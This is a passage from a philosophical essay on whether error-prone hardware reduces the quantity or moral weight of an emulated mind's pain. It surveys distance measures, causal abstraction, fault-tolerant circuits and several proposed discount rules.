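Another approach is to measure how far the noisy machine is from a perfect one using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probability on one machine and its probability on the other. This measure also gives different results for steps and runs. For a single operation, a perfect gate gives a wrong output with probability 0 and the woman's gate with probability 0.01, so the distance is 0.01. The probability of completing a thousand operations without an error is 1 for the perfect machine and 0.00004 for the noisy one, so the distance for the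 run is 0.99996.

Computer scientists who check the behaviour of probabilistic systems often use a more elaborate measure, the probabilistic bisimilarity distance. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, explain it with two machines running side by side. We can coordinate the machines' random choices in any way that preserves each machine's own probabilities. The distance is the probability that the machines ever show different labels, such as different colours of the traffic light, when we coordinate their choices to make that probability as low as possible. It is zero exactly when the machines behave equivalently.

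The word "ever" has a large effect on the distance. A light with a perfect gate never departs from its table, while the noisy light has a 1 per cent chance of departing at every tick and will almost certainly do so eventually. The distance between them is therefore 1, the maximum. It would still be 1 if the gate erred once in a trillion operations, but 0 if the gate never erred.

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two coins. One always lands heads, and the other has a tiny chance of landing tails. If the tossing continues until tails comes up, the distance between them is 1, however tiny that chance is. In another example, two people each toss a coin until they get tails. One coin is fair, and the other lands tails with probability 0.5 + ε. The distance is ε/(0.5 + ε), which is 0.2 when ε is 0.125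 and approaches 0 as ε does.

The second pair of machines can end up in the same final state. In their later paper, Fatmi and colleagues prove that the distance between machines that start out equivalent stays small under every small change in the probabilities if and only if we can run them jointly so that they are certain to reach the same state. With a gate error rate of one in a billion, the woman's computer is at a distance of about one in a million from a perfect one if her program stops after a thousand operations, and at a distance of 1 if it runs forever. It would be strange if how fully the computer ran this afternoon's burn depended on whether anyone would ever switch it off.

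Fatmi and colleagues mention an older distance that does not jump in this way, but machines that are close by that measure can behave very differently in the long run. That is a serious fault for an engineer, though it may be an advantage for someone who wants to know about pain during a single afternoon.

### Which states should count

So far every step has had the same error rate. On a real machine, the rate may depend on the state and input, and we then have to decide whether to average over them or use the worst case. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) face this choice in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, which examines how well a simple causal model approximates a detailed one. Their running example is a model of El Niño that replaces a map of wind speeds and sea temperatures with a few broad variables. One of their measures is the largest error that any permitted intervention could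 produce. Another averages the error over background conditions, and a third is the probability that the error exceeds some serious amount.

To score the traffic light, we could give each combination of state and input a weight, multiply the weight by the probability that the light makes the right transition from there, and add up the results. The table below shows the scores for three faulty lights. One has a gate that errs at random an eighth of the time, another has a gate stuck at 0, and the third has a snapped button wire, so the button's signal never reaches the gate.

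| Faulty light | All eight combinations equal | Quiet night | Busy day | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Gate stuck at 0 | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Button wire snapped | 0.875 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The quiet-night column gives equal weight to red, green and amber with the button up. In the busy-day column, someone holds the button down on half of the ticks when the light is red. With equal weights, the lights are equally good. The light with the snapped wire is perfect on a quiet night and useless in the worst case.

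The weights on unused combinations make this a score for counterfactual range. Someone who agrees with Bishop that unused branches don't matter would give them no weight, so the snapped wire wouldn't lower the score on a quiet night. Someone who follows Chalmers's definition strictly would insist on scoring by the worst case. Someone who wants a compromise could arrive at most of the numbers between 0 and 1.

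Weighting all states equally gives absurd results for large machines, because almost all of the weight falls on jumbled states that no brain would ever enter. A hundred bits have about 10³⁰ possible states, and a run of a million ticks visits at most a million of them. If a computer of that size handled every state correctly except the ones in the woman's burn, it would fail at every moment of her pain and still score within one part in 10²⁴ of perfect.

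It seems more sensible to favour states that the woman might have entered if her day had gone slightly differently. Beckers and colleagues use weights for a similar reason, since a simple model is partly meant to leave out rare boundary cases. But there is no obvious rule for how slight a difference must be, or how quickly the weights should fall as the differences grow.

There is also more than one way to put a machine into an unused state. Beckers and colleagues use the example of setting a room to 70°F. Someone could in principle do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes an even temperature far more likely. They therefore assign probabilities to the physical ways of carrying out the same intervention.

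The music-box drum shows how much the choice of test can matter. If we turn the drum to each colour, with the button up and then down, it makes the right transition in five cases out of six, failing only at red with the button down. If we instead leave the drum at a random position and change the stored bits by hand, its next pin overwrites our changes. Over all eight combinations, it is then right only a third of the time. The second test is better at revealing that the bits have no influence on what comes next.

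Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open because researchers care about different things. One may need to predict people's height accurately, while another may not care about height. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) also lets the acceptable error between a theory's prediction and the physical outcome vary. An undergraduate measuring a familiar device can accept a larger error than a team searching for the Higgs boson. Letting researchers choose the standard is reasonable in science, but the amount of pain in the woman's computer should not depend on who is studying it.

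A fixed threshold would remove some of this freedom. In *Autonomous Physical Computation*, a noisy system implements a transition only if it reaches the right successor with probability at least 1 − δ from every physical condition that counts as the starting state, and from conditions very near them. This is a worst-case rule for single steps. The noisy traffic light passes if δ is 0.01 and fails if δ is 0.001. The rule gives only a pass or a fail, but we could use the smallest δ that a system satisfies as a measure.

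### Testing the causes inside

A more demanding test is to reach into the machine, change one of its internal values and see whether the change has the right effects. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard build an account of implementation on this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They describe both the physical system and the computation as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for how each variable depends on others. The system implements the computation if the two models match under interventions:

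τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed model, perhaps of voltages, and H is the computation. We can make a change i to the voltages, let the system run and use τ to translate the resulting voltages into states of the computation, or we can make the corresponding change ω(i) to the computation and run that. The results must agree for every change that has a counterpart in the computation. In the traffic light, forcing the voltage that stores the right-hand bit from low to high at red should have the same effect as changing the colour from red to green in the table.

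This account captures much of what Chalmers wanted from his strong conditionals, and it does not require each component of the computation to have its own region of the machine. But it needs limits on which translations are allowed, since the theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that it otherwise counts far too many networks as running a given algorithm. The contrived translations that the theorem relies on were very hard to find in practice. By contrast, Geiger and his coauthors report that a simple rotation of the variables was enough to find the expected algorithm in a network that had learned to compare pairs of objects.

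They leave out probability for simplicity, although they think much of the account would generalise. How it is extended matters for unreliable gates. Beckers and colleagues add probability by keeping every rule deterministic and putting all the chance into background variables. This suits Bostrom's gate with a core, because the chance device can be one of the variables, and the model then records when the core was working. It does not suit the gate without a core, because we would have to invent a hidden variable that settles in advance whether the gate will err, and by definition nothing settles that for this gate.

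Exact matching is also all or nothing, so researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks use graded versions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) measures partial success with one of these, interchange-intervention accuracy. A researcher runs the system on one input, replaces an internal value with the value it would have had on a different input, and checks whether the resulting output is the one the algorithm requires. The accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which it is.

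We can try this on the traffic light over two ticks with the button up. We start the light at one colour and, after the first tick, replace its stored bits with those it would have had if it had started at a second colour, possibly the same one. Then we run the second tick. There are nine pairs of starting colours, including three in which both are the same. A perfect light passes all nine tests. The noisy light passes about 98 per cent of the time, since the gate must be right twice. The drum passes only the three tests in which the swap changes nothing, because its second pin does not depend on the bits, so its accuracy is one third. A pair of coins scores one quarter. On an ordinary quiet night, the drum makes fewer mistakes than the noisy light, but on this test it scores much closer to the coins.

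The measure also has built-in weights. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives every combination of inputs equal weight in its average. The swapped values all come from inputs that the system could receive, so states that no input produces, like the light's colourless state, get no weight. This seems better than weighting every possible state equally, though it still gives bizarre inputs as much weight as ordinary ones.

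*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general recipe for measuring partial implementation. We choose a way to compare outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. In one of the paper's examples, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the simpler one adds only multiples of ten. Rounding 17 and 25 down to multiples of ten before adding gives 30, but adding first and then rounding down gives 40. The two results differ by 10 whenever the final digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5, as the paper finds. By the same reasoning, the results match 55 per cent of the time, and the worst error is 10. All three figures correctly describe the same relation between the two models, and they differ because each is a different statistic.

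Researchers developed these measures to explain what neural networks do, and none proposed them as measures of experience. But Geiger and his coauthors discuss a case similar to the woman's, in which a network follows an algorithm except on one pair of inputs. Strictly speaking, the network implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the mistake. They suggest that the original may still explain the network better, because it is simpler or because the network treats the mistake as something to correct. The woman's computer might then be running her original program in the sense that matters for explanation, even though it exactly implements a noisier one. It is harder to say whether that sense is also the one that matters for pain, because the network works the same way whichever description we find more useful.

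### Integrated information

The measures so far all start with an intended computation and score how closely the machine matches it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts instead with the physical system's own transition probabilities. It measures how much the system's present state constrains its other states, and how much of that constraint would disappear if we cut the system into parts. The theory ties the amount of consciousness to the result.

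In an early version of integrated information theory, two components that perfectly copy each other's previous value have 2 bits of integrated information. If each copies wrongly one time in a hundred, they have about 1.84 bits, and if each is wrong half the time, they have none. In each case the total is twice the capacity of a single gate with that error rate, so the loss from unreliable parts can be calculated exactly.

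But the formula does not refer to an intended computation, so it cannot distinguish errors from correct operation. Two components that copy wrongly 99 times in a hundred also have 1.84 bits. The calculation gives equal weight, by stipulation, to every earlier state the components could have been in, including ones they never enter. It also gives the same result for Bostrom's different gates unless we list the cores and chance devices as separate components.

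Defenders of integrated information theory apply it to the hardware, not the program, and generally hold that an ordinary digital computer has very little integrated information whatever it runs. On that view, even a perfect computer would not feel the woman's burn, so computationalism is false. The theory shows that an amount of consciousness could depend on reliability in a precise way, but it can't be used to measure how far a machine implements a program.

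### Tomasik's weighted interpretations

Brian Tomasik's proposal on Reducing Suffering was made with minds in mind from the start. He doubts that a physical system has one true computation that we could hold it to. We can interpret the same voltages as many different computations, and he suggests counting all of them, each with a weight:

moral value of p = Σ w(p, i, c) × V(c)

Here p is the physical system, i is an interpretation of it, and c is the computation p performs under that interpretation. V(c) is the moral value of the computation, and w is the weight the interpretation should get. The sum runs over all interpretations, and the weights for any one system add to 1. If an interpretation on which the woman's computer runs her burn has a value of −100 and a weight of 0.7, and every other interpretation has a value of zero, the total is −70.

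Tomasik credits Paul Almond with the general idea of measuring how much a system seems to implement an algorithm. Almond also thought that a sufficiently complex interpretation could find any algorithm in a single electron. Tomasik is unsure about this, because implementation usually requires a separate physical state for each state of the computation. He finds a related proposal in Godfrey-Smith's *Triviality arguments against functionalism*. Godfrey-Smith prefers a "gradient distinction" to a sharp boundary between more and less natural realizations, but only among systems with the right inputs and outputs.

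The weights depend on several factors, including simplicity. Tomasik suggests we might measure simplicity by the length K, in bits, of the shortest program that translates a description of the physical system into a description of the computation. The weight could then be proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so an interpretation that takes ten more bits to specify would get about a thousandth of the weight. The claim that Putnam's rock implements the computation in the woman's brain would get almost no weight, because a list pairing each of the rock's conditions with a state of her brain would be enormously long.

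Two other factors are reliability, taken from Chalmers's complaint about the rock, and counterfactual robustness. Tomasik illustrates robustness with a program that sends Santa Claus to New York if the wind is blowing in London, and otherwise has the Earth orbit the sun. On a windless day, the world follows the second branch correctly. But Santa would not have set off if the wind had been blowing, so the claim that the world is running this program deserves less weight. Tomasik, who shares Bishop's doubts, resists giving an interpretation zero weight just because it fails on an unused branch.

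He gives no formula for reliability, so we cannot calculate from his proposal how much weight the woman's burn loses when her gates err one time in a hundred. The weights must also add up to 1, so whatever her original program loses goes to other interpretations, including the noisier program that her computer runs exactly. If that program is just as painful, the total may barely change. We therefore still have to decide which noisy programs are enough for the same pain, which is the problem that the probabilistic automaton raised.

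Weighting interpretations by simplicity would give those that describe very simple computations far more weight than any that describe a human mind. For example, we can interpret any physical process as a machine that moves from one state to another and stops, by calling everything before noon the first state and everything afterwards the second. This interpretation even passes the test of robustness. Tomasik replies that simple computations may have so little value that they don't dominate the total, but he also takes seriously the possibility that they do, and that most suffering occurs in simple physical processes.

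He also considers a version based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. We pretend that some random computation produced the physical system's behaviour, and ask which computation and interpretation are most probable given what the system did:

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i)

The last term favours simple computations and interpretations, while the term before it favours those that predict the physical details well. A computation that specifies only whether a bit is 0 or 1 can't predict the exact voltage, so it needs a probability distribution over the voltages that could represent each bit.

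Suppose the woman's computer gets through a thousand operations without an error. In this version, her original program gives that trace a probability of 1, while the noisy program gives it only 1 in 23,000. The evidence therefore favours the original program by 23,000 to one, even though the noisy program describes the gates correctly. A single error would rule out the original program, because it gives errors a probability of zero. Tomasik allows us to include what the system would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did. Some of those hypothetical runs would contain errors even if the actual run had none, so the evidence would then favour the noisy program.

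His own, more general objection is that with enough data the method may arrive at the laws of physics, since scientists also look for theories that are simple and predict the data well. These laws predict the voltages better than any program about a burned hand, and a long run supplies enough evidence to outweigh their complexity. The most probable "computation" would then be physics itself, rather than the kind of program the method was meant to find. At that level, the woman's gates make no errors, since everything they do follows from the laws.

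## Component errors, system errors and redundancy

An error at one level of a machine may not be an error at another. So far, the burned woman's computer has been at least as unreliable as its gates, because nothing in it corrected their errors. But engineers can build a machine that is far more reliable than its parts, so we can't infer how often the whole machine goes wrong from the error rate of a gate.

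### Voting out errors

Von Neumann explained how to do this in his 1952 lectures, which appeared in print in 1956. He first considered a circuit that stores one bit by feeding its output back into itself. If each cycle flips the bit by mistake with probability ε, then after s cycles

probability that the bit is right = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the probability that the bit holds its original value is 91 per cent after ten cycles and 57 per cent after a hundred. It approaches 50 per cent, at which point the bit carries no information about its original value. Gács points out that stored information always decays like this unless the machine actively maintains it.

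One way to maintain it is triple redundancy. Three copies of a gate receive the same inputs and send their outputs to a voter, a component that outputs whichever value at least two of them gave. If each copy errs independently with probability η, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies err or all three do:

3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

For the woman's gates, η is 0.01 and the result is 0.000298, or about 3 errors in 10,000 operations. With perfect voters, her computer would run a thousand steps of her program without an error about 74 per cent of the time, instead of once in 23,000 attempts.

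But a voter is also made of parts that can fail. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the error rate of the whole arrangement is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With both rates at 0.01, this comes to 0.0103, slightly worse than a single gate with no voter. A machine that delivers its answer on one wire cannot be more reliable than the last component on that wire.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, use three voters instead of one. Each voter receives all three outputs and feeds one of the three copies of the next gate. A faulty voter spoils only one of the three wires, and the next vote can correct it. If three voters, each with a 1 per cent error rate, refresh a bit on three wires every cycle, the majority value flips only about 3 times in 10,000 cycles. The error rate is low again because the majority of the wires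 now determines the bit's value, so no single wire has to be right.

Von Neumann's main construction, which he called multiplexing, uses much larger groups. Each wire becomes a bundle of N wires. The bundle stands for 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires carry a 1, and for 0 if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between is a malfunction. Each gate becomes N gates in parallel, followed by a stage that reduces the share of wires carrying the wrong value.

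The cleaning stage uses NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the correct value is 1 and 95 per cent of the wires carry it. If we pair the wires at random and send each pair through a NAND gate, both inputs are 1 about 90 per cent of the time, so about 10 per cent of the outputs are 1. If we then pair those outputs at random and send them through a second set of NAND gates, only about 1 per cent of the pairs contain two 1s, so about 99 per cent of the final outputs are 1. The two rounds reduce the share of wrong wires from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Noisy NAND gates do a little worse, but von Neumann calculated that the method works as long as each gate's error rate is below 1.07 per cent.

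Von Neumann calculated that if individual gates err once in 200 operations, a multiplexed gate with bundles of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 times in 100. With bundles of 20,000, it malfunctions less than once in 10¹⁸ operations, but this takes about 60,000 gates for every gate in the original design, which he considered impractical with the technology of his day. Later constructions need fewer gates. According to *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* (2025), a circuit of size V can be made reliable with a circuit no larger than some constant times V log V.

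### How much noise is too much

Voting works only if a voter's output can be more reliable than its inputs. Von Neumann noticed that this is impossible for a three-input voter that errs at least one time in six. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no other use of three-input gates can overcome this limit. If a result depends on enough inputs, at least one of them has to pass through a long series of gates to reach the output. Majority voting is the best way to preserve a bit along such a series, but at error rates of 1/6 or more, the bit still degrades until it is little better than a random guess. Every function can be computed reliably at error rates below 1/6.

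"Reliably" here means only that the output favours the right answer by some fixed amount, whatever the inputs, as Evans and Schulman (2003) explain in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. They found the exact error threshold for every odd number of inputs, which is about 23 per cent for gates with five. For two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger (1998) found a threshold of 8.856 per cent in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, and Unger (2007) showed in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that other two-input gates do no better. The threshold also depends on how many signal values a wire can carry. In *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) show that two-input gates with a third value to flag errors can compute reliably at any error rate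 below 1/6.

The burned woman's gates err 1 per cent of the time, well below all these thresholds. But the theorems might not apply to her computer. They hold only if gates fail independently, and three copies of a calculation on one defective processor might all give the same wrong answer. They also cover only formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to just one other gate, though Unger conjectures that the two-input threshold holds for other circuits too.

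The constructions that work right up to the thresholds also need every gate to have the same, known error rate. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that improving some of the gates can make the whole machine less reliable, even though the average error rate falls. There is an error rate below 8.856 per cent at which reliable computation is possible if all gates share it, but impossible for almost all functions if an adversary may make any of the gates perfect.

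### Which errors should count

Two hypothetical computers run the woman's program on gates that err once in 200 operations. The plain computer uses one gate for each gate the program requires, and the multiplexed computer uses bundles of 20,000 wires. In this example, updating one simulated neuron takes a thousand steps of the program, a moment of pain takes a trillion, and any uncorrected error spoils the result.

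| Where we count errors | Plain computer | Multiplexed computer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gates | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | Both run her mind equally well |
| Logical bits, after correction | 1 in 200 | Under 1 in 10¹⁸ | The plain computer is slightly worse |
| Simulated neurons | 99.3 per cent | Under 1 in 10¹⁵ | The plain computer hardly runs her mind |
| Whole moments of pain | Practically 100 per cent | Under 1 in a million | Only the multiplexed computer runs her mind |

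Bostrom's unreliable computers have no error correction, so he does not have to choose between these levels. If we apply his sliding scale of experience to single gates, we discount the multiplexed computer's experience as much as the plain one's, although the multiplexed computer almost never makes a mistake in running the woman's program.

Requiring a perfect trace at the level of gates would have an even stranger result. About 300 of the multiplexed computer's gates give wrong outputs at every step of the program, so its gates never go through exactly the right states, whereas the plain computer's gates might, by an extraordinary coincidence. We would have to say that the plain computer's lucky run produces the pain but that the multiplexed computer, which runs the program dependably every day, does not.

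The same reasoning also applies to the parts of a gate. The current through a transistor consists of many electrons that each move noisily, so a good gate is already something like a bundle. If noise in the parts always counted against the whole, no gate would be perfect and there would be no baseline from which to discount.

It makes more sense to count errors in the states named in the program. On a multiplexed computer, one bit of the woman's state corresponds to a whole bundle, and a bundle with 96 per cent of its wires at 1 is in the same state as a bundle with 99 per cent. *Autonomous Physical Computation* defines abstract states in much this way. Such a state is a very long list of wire patterns joined by "or". This is somewhat similar to Putnam's treatment of the rock, except that here any pattern on the list would lead to the right next bundle, however the machine had come to be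 in it.

We still have to choose between counting errors in bits and counting them in neurons. A wrong bit that changes no neuron's firing should not count if the pattern of firing is enough for the woman's mind, but it might count if some finer process inside neurons matters too. Whole mental states are a poor choice because a single error in a trillion steps would count as much as a million errors, and because the same experience of a burn could probably accompany many slightly different patterns of firing.

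The word "corrected" can also refer to more than one level. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) describes how engineers can treat an error-correcting circuit as an ordinary circuit and protect it again. Each round of protection creates another level with its own error rate. We can't choose which of these rates to use without a theory of which computations are enough for a mind.

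### Does tripled hardware make three minds?

If copying a mind creates another mind, protecting the woman's computer with triple redundancy might triple her pain. Bostrom considers a similar case in which he replaces every gate with two parallel gates whose outputs rejoin before the next gate. He denies that this creates a second mind, for two reasons. The two halves of the circuit cannot compute independently, because if one gate in a pair were disconnected, the other would keep the same computation going. And the only things that happen twice are operations such as turning a 0 into a 1, which are far too simple to produce an experience.

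A second experience begins only once the separate stretch is large enough, and stays separate long enough, to produce an experience by itself. The same was true when he insulated the components one after another.

Three gates that vote after every operation are like Bostrom's paired gates, so they add no minds. Three whole computers that run the program separately and vote only on the final output would, by the same test, produce three pains. Engineers have good reason to prefer frequent votes. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer that has a 37 per cent chance of finishing a job without a failure. Tripling the whole computer and voting at the end lowers the chance to about 31 per cent, because at least two of the three copies will probably have failed. Dividing the computer into 60 modules, and tripling and voting on each, raises it to 95 per cent if the voters are perfect. Real voters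 can fail too, so adding more of them eventually makes the computer less reliable.

So effective redundancy usually adds no minds. But suppose three complete computers vote on their entire state at every tick. None of them runs separately for longer than a tick, so by Bostrom's test there is one mind. If we remove the voters and no errors occur, all three computers go through the same states as before, but by the same test there are now three minds. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a larger case, in which a hundred copies of a simulated world never communicate and stay in step only because their hardware is reliable. The number of pains can therefore depend on voters that never corrected an error, much as a toothache depended on idle metal strips in Maudlin's machine.

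Voting can also reduce the total quantity of pain. If each of the three computers produced 0.98 of a pain on its own, together they would produce 2.94. If they vote after every operation, they produce one pain at most. The quantity of pain therefore depends on how the copies are connected, as well as on how often they fail.

### After an error

Redundancy stops some component errors from affecting the rest of the computation. Suppose one of three copies of a gate outputs 1 instead of 0 while the woman's hand hurts. The voter receives 0, 1 and 0, and passes on 0. The program continues as written, and the other two copies have responded properly to their inputs, so the machine still implements the woman's mind in full. This differs from Bostrom's example of a disabled gate that happens to produce the right output, because that gate's inputs have no effect.

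An error can also disappear without a vote to correct it. If it changes only the last digit of a simulated neuron's voltage, the neuron may still fire at the same moment. The machine has then departed from the program at the level of bits but not of neurons.

Now suppose the error makes a neuron fire when it should have stayed silent. The extra signal spreads, and the woman thinks of her sister instead of the cold tap. After that one error, every gate follows its rule again, so the machine runs the same program from a different state. The trace no longer matches a perfect computer's, and a score for the whole run would fall to zero. But although the error changed which experiences she had, it is hard to see why there should be any less pain. Someone who thinks implementation is all or nothing can say that it lapsed for a single tick, but they would then have to explain whether the pain lapsed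 too.

A third error might change the address from which the computer fetches its next instruction. The computer then runs the stored strengths of the woman's synapses as program code and quickly overwrites much of her simulated brain. The processor still works as well as before, so the computer still implements the processor's own computation. But the computer's states no longer correspond to states of her brain, except under a contrived translation. Her mind is no longer running, although the pain she felt before the error still happened.

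A score based on gates would be the same before and after this last error, because the gates are no less reliable. That is a strong reason not to use gate errors alone to measure how much of a mind is present. Some programs, however, have rules that let them recover from errors that would end others. When the traffic light enters its colourless state, for example, its table sends it to amber on the next tick and it carries on normally.

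### Noise that belongs to the program

Some programs are supposed to behave randomly. A randomized algorithm makes some of its choices by chance, and a stochastic neuron model gives each neuron a probability of firing instead of a fixed rule. If the model gives a neuron a 30 per cent chance of firing, the neuron can fire or stay silent without error. An error occurs only if its actual chance of firing differs from 30 per cent.

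Suppose the neuron's output passes through a gate that flips it 1 per cent of the time. The probability of firing becomes

0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.304

The gate errs once in a hundred operations, but the neuron's probability of firing is off by only 0.4 percentage points. If the probability specified in the model were 50 per cent, the gate's errors would not change it. The same error rate would be a serious fault in a part of the program that adds numbers.

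Stochastic models are a problem for Bostrom's idea that experience varies with how deterministic the components are. Two emulations could run the same stochastic model, one using physical noise to decide when neurons fire and the other using a pseudorandom generator, a fixed formula whose outputs look random. If experience depended on determinism, the second emulation would have more of it, even though the first follows the model more literally. It would be better to say that the amount of experience depends on how closely the machine's probabilities match those in the program. Bostrom could accept this, because his example involves a deterministic program, in which every probability is 0 or 1.

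Whether noise counts as intended should not depend on what the engineers wanted. If a cheap computer's faulty gates gave its simulated neurons exactly the firing probabilities of a good stochastic model, the computer would implement that model whether or not anyone had planned it. Noise can even be useful. Unger notes that circuits could turn a guaranteed amount of noise into random bits. This would let them solve some problems more efficiently if randomized algorithms are more powerful than deterministic ones, though most computer scientists doubt that they are.

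Brains are the best argument against treating every departure from determinism as a fault. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, Warren McCulloch recalls von Neumann asking how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Von Neumann estimated in his lectures that a nervous system that used multiplexing, and whose parts erred once in 200 operations, would need bundles of about 28,000 fibres to keep serious errors to one in 10,000 years. He doubted that the nervous system follows such a rigid plan, and McCulloch writes in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than real brains have. Brains produce whole pains with unreliable parts, however they cope with the noise. If all randomness reduced the quantity of pain, the woman's original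 burn would also have caused only a fraction of a pain, and it would be unclear why a perfectly deterministic computer should set the standard for a whole one.

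## Whether error rates should reduce moral weight in proportion

Suppose, all the same, that a perfect computer does set the standard for a whole pain, and that we know a machine's error rate at whichever level matters. The simplest way to turn that rate into a moral weight is a proportional discount, in which each extra error per thousand operations lowers the weight by the same amount. The argument for it needs three premises:

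1. The moral weight of an experience is proportional to its quantity.
2. The quantity of an experience equals the degree to which the machine implements the computation behind it.
3. That degree falls in a straight line as the error rate rises, from 1 for a machine that never errs to 0 for a machine whose outputs are random.

For a single gate, this is the measure rescaled so that a coin toss scores zero:

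moral weight = 1 − 2 × error rate

The burned woman's pain would keep 98 per cent of its moral weight. A machine that produced 0.85 of a mind would have an error rate of 7.5 per cent.

Nobody seems to have defended all three premises in print, though Bostrom comes closest. His moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain fits the first premise, and he links the quantity of experience to how deterministic the components are, which is close to the second. He says only that this quantity varies smoothly, which does not establish the third premise because a smooth relationship need not be linear.

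Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list "implementation robustness" among the ways the quantity of experience might come in degrees. By this they mean how unambiguously a system implements a particular computation. They also propose that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. All their propositions are tentative, and they give no rule for how much experience a loss of robustness would remove.

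Brian Tomasik's view leads to a discount, though he doesn't believe in a hidden quantity of experience. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?* (2013), he holds that we have to decide how far a physical process counts as an instance of an algorithm we care about, and that our concern should depend on the answer. Moral weight then depends directly on the degree of implementation, which merges the first two premises. He doesn't give a formula for reliability either.

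The first premise has opponents too. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, argues that we should take seriously the view that a being matters morally because of its functional properties, and that consciousness may add relatively little. If so, reducing the quantity of the woman's experience would hardly change her moral weight. But unreliable hardware might still lower it, because functional properties presumably include capacities such as planning. Someone whose planning fails half the time has less of that capacity, even on a day when it works every time.

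### Why a straight line?

The best case for the third premise starts from Bostrom's gate with a core. In the woman's computer, the inputs of such a gate would control its output in 98 per cent of operations. If only the controlled operations contributed to the pain, and each contributed equally, 98 per cent of the pain would remain.

But a pain is probably not a sum of contributions from single gates. Bostrom says that one gate's operation is far too simple to produce an experience. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* assumes that conscious neural activity has a particular kind of holistic structure. If something similar is true of emulations, losing 2 per cent of the contributions might leave the pain unchanged or greatly reduce it. The calculation also doesn't apply to a gate without a core, which has no controlled and uncontrolled operations to count.

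Someone could defend the straight line more modestly, as an approximation. Most smooth curves look straight over a short enough stretch, and good hardware has error rates very close to zero. But the slope of the line depends on the measure of partial implementation, and some measures give curves that are completely flat at zero while others give curves that are vertical there. The modest defence therefore supports a discount proportional to the error rate, but leaves open whether the constant of proportionality is two, a thousand or zero.

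If moral weight falls in proportion to the error rate, moving errors between two machines that run the same pain leaves their total weight unchanged, as long as their average error rate stays the same. If weight follows a curve instead, the total depends on how the errors are divided between the machines. Proportionality is therefore convenient, but that isn't evidence that experience works this way.

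### Other ways to discount

One alternative is to give an experience its full weight whenever the machine is reliable enough, and no weight otherwise. This fits how we think about other things machines do. A radio with a faulty circuit that might have crackled but didn't has still played the whole song. On this view, a machine must be reliable enough to run a mind at all, but reliability beyond that point adds no moral weight.

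It is hard to decide where to put the threshold. *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) discusses a similar problem with requiring a conscious system's physical states to be "natural" instead of gerrymandered. Naturalness comes in degrees and has no obvious cut-off, which is awkward if consciousness does not come in degrees. Chalmers objected to such requirements for this reason, but Shiller suspects that theories based on functional organisation cannot avoid vagueness.

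Circuit theory provides one non-arbitrary threshold, an error rate of 8.856 per cent for two-input NAND gates, but this is a limit on what someone could build with the gates. The woman's computer contains no redundancy, so nothing special happens inside it when its error rate passes that threshold.

A curved discount avoids the threshold and keeps Bostrom's two endpoints. It could be almost flat for small error rates and fall faster later, as in

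moral weight = 1 − (2 × error rate)²

which gives the woman's pain a weight of 0.9996. This suits anyone who thinks that rare errors hardly matter but that coin-tossing gates produce no mind. A curve could also fall steeply at first. If moral weight followed the information capacity of a gate, the same pain would have a weight of 0.92. A curved discount can therefore fit almost any intuition, but someone who adopts one needs a reason for its shape besides the intuitions it was meant to fit.

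Others would discount only for changes that the woman could feel. Her pain would matter less if errors dulled it, because it would hurt less, but errors that left it unchanged would not reduce its weight. Bostrom and Shulman classify the strength of a pain as part of an experience's quality and robustness as part of its quantity, so this rule would discount for reduced strength but not for reduced robustness.

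The best argument for this rule is Tomasik's Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability. If you can't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you are, the two minds deserve equal moral weight. On a lucky run, the woman can't tell whether her gates are perfect or noisy, so her pain should have the same weight on both computers. Tomasik thinks that even Boltzmann brains, an extreme case of a lucky run in which a brain forms by chance from random matter, count morally.

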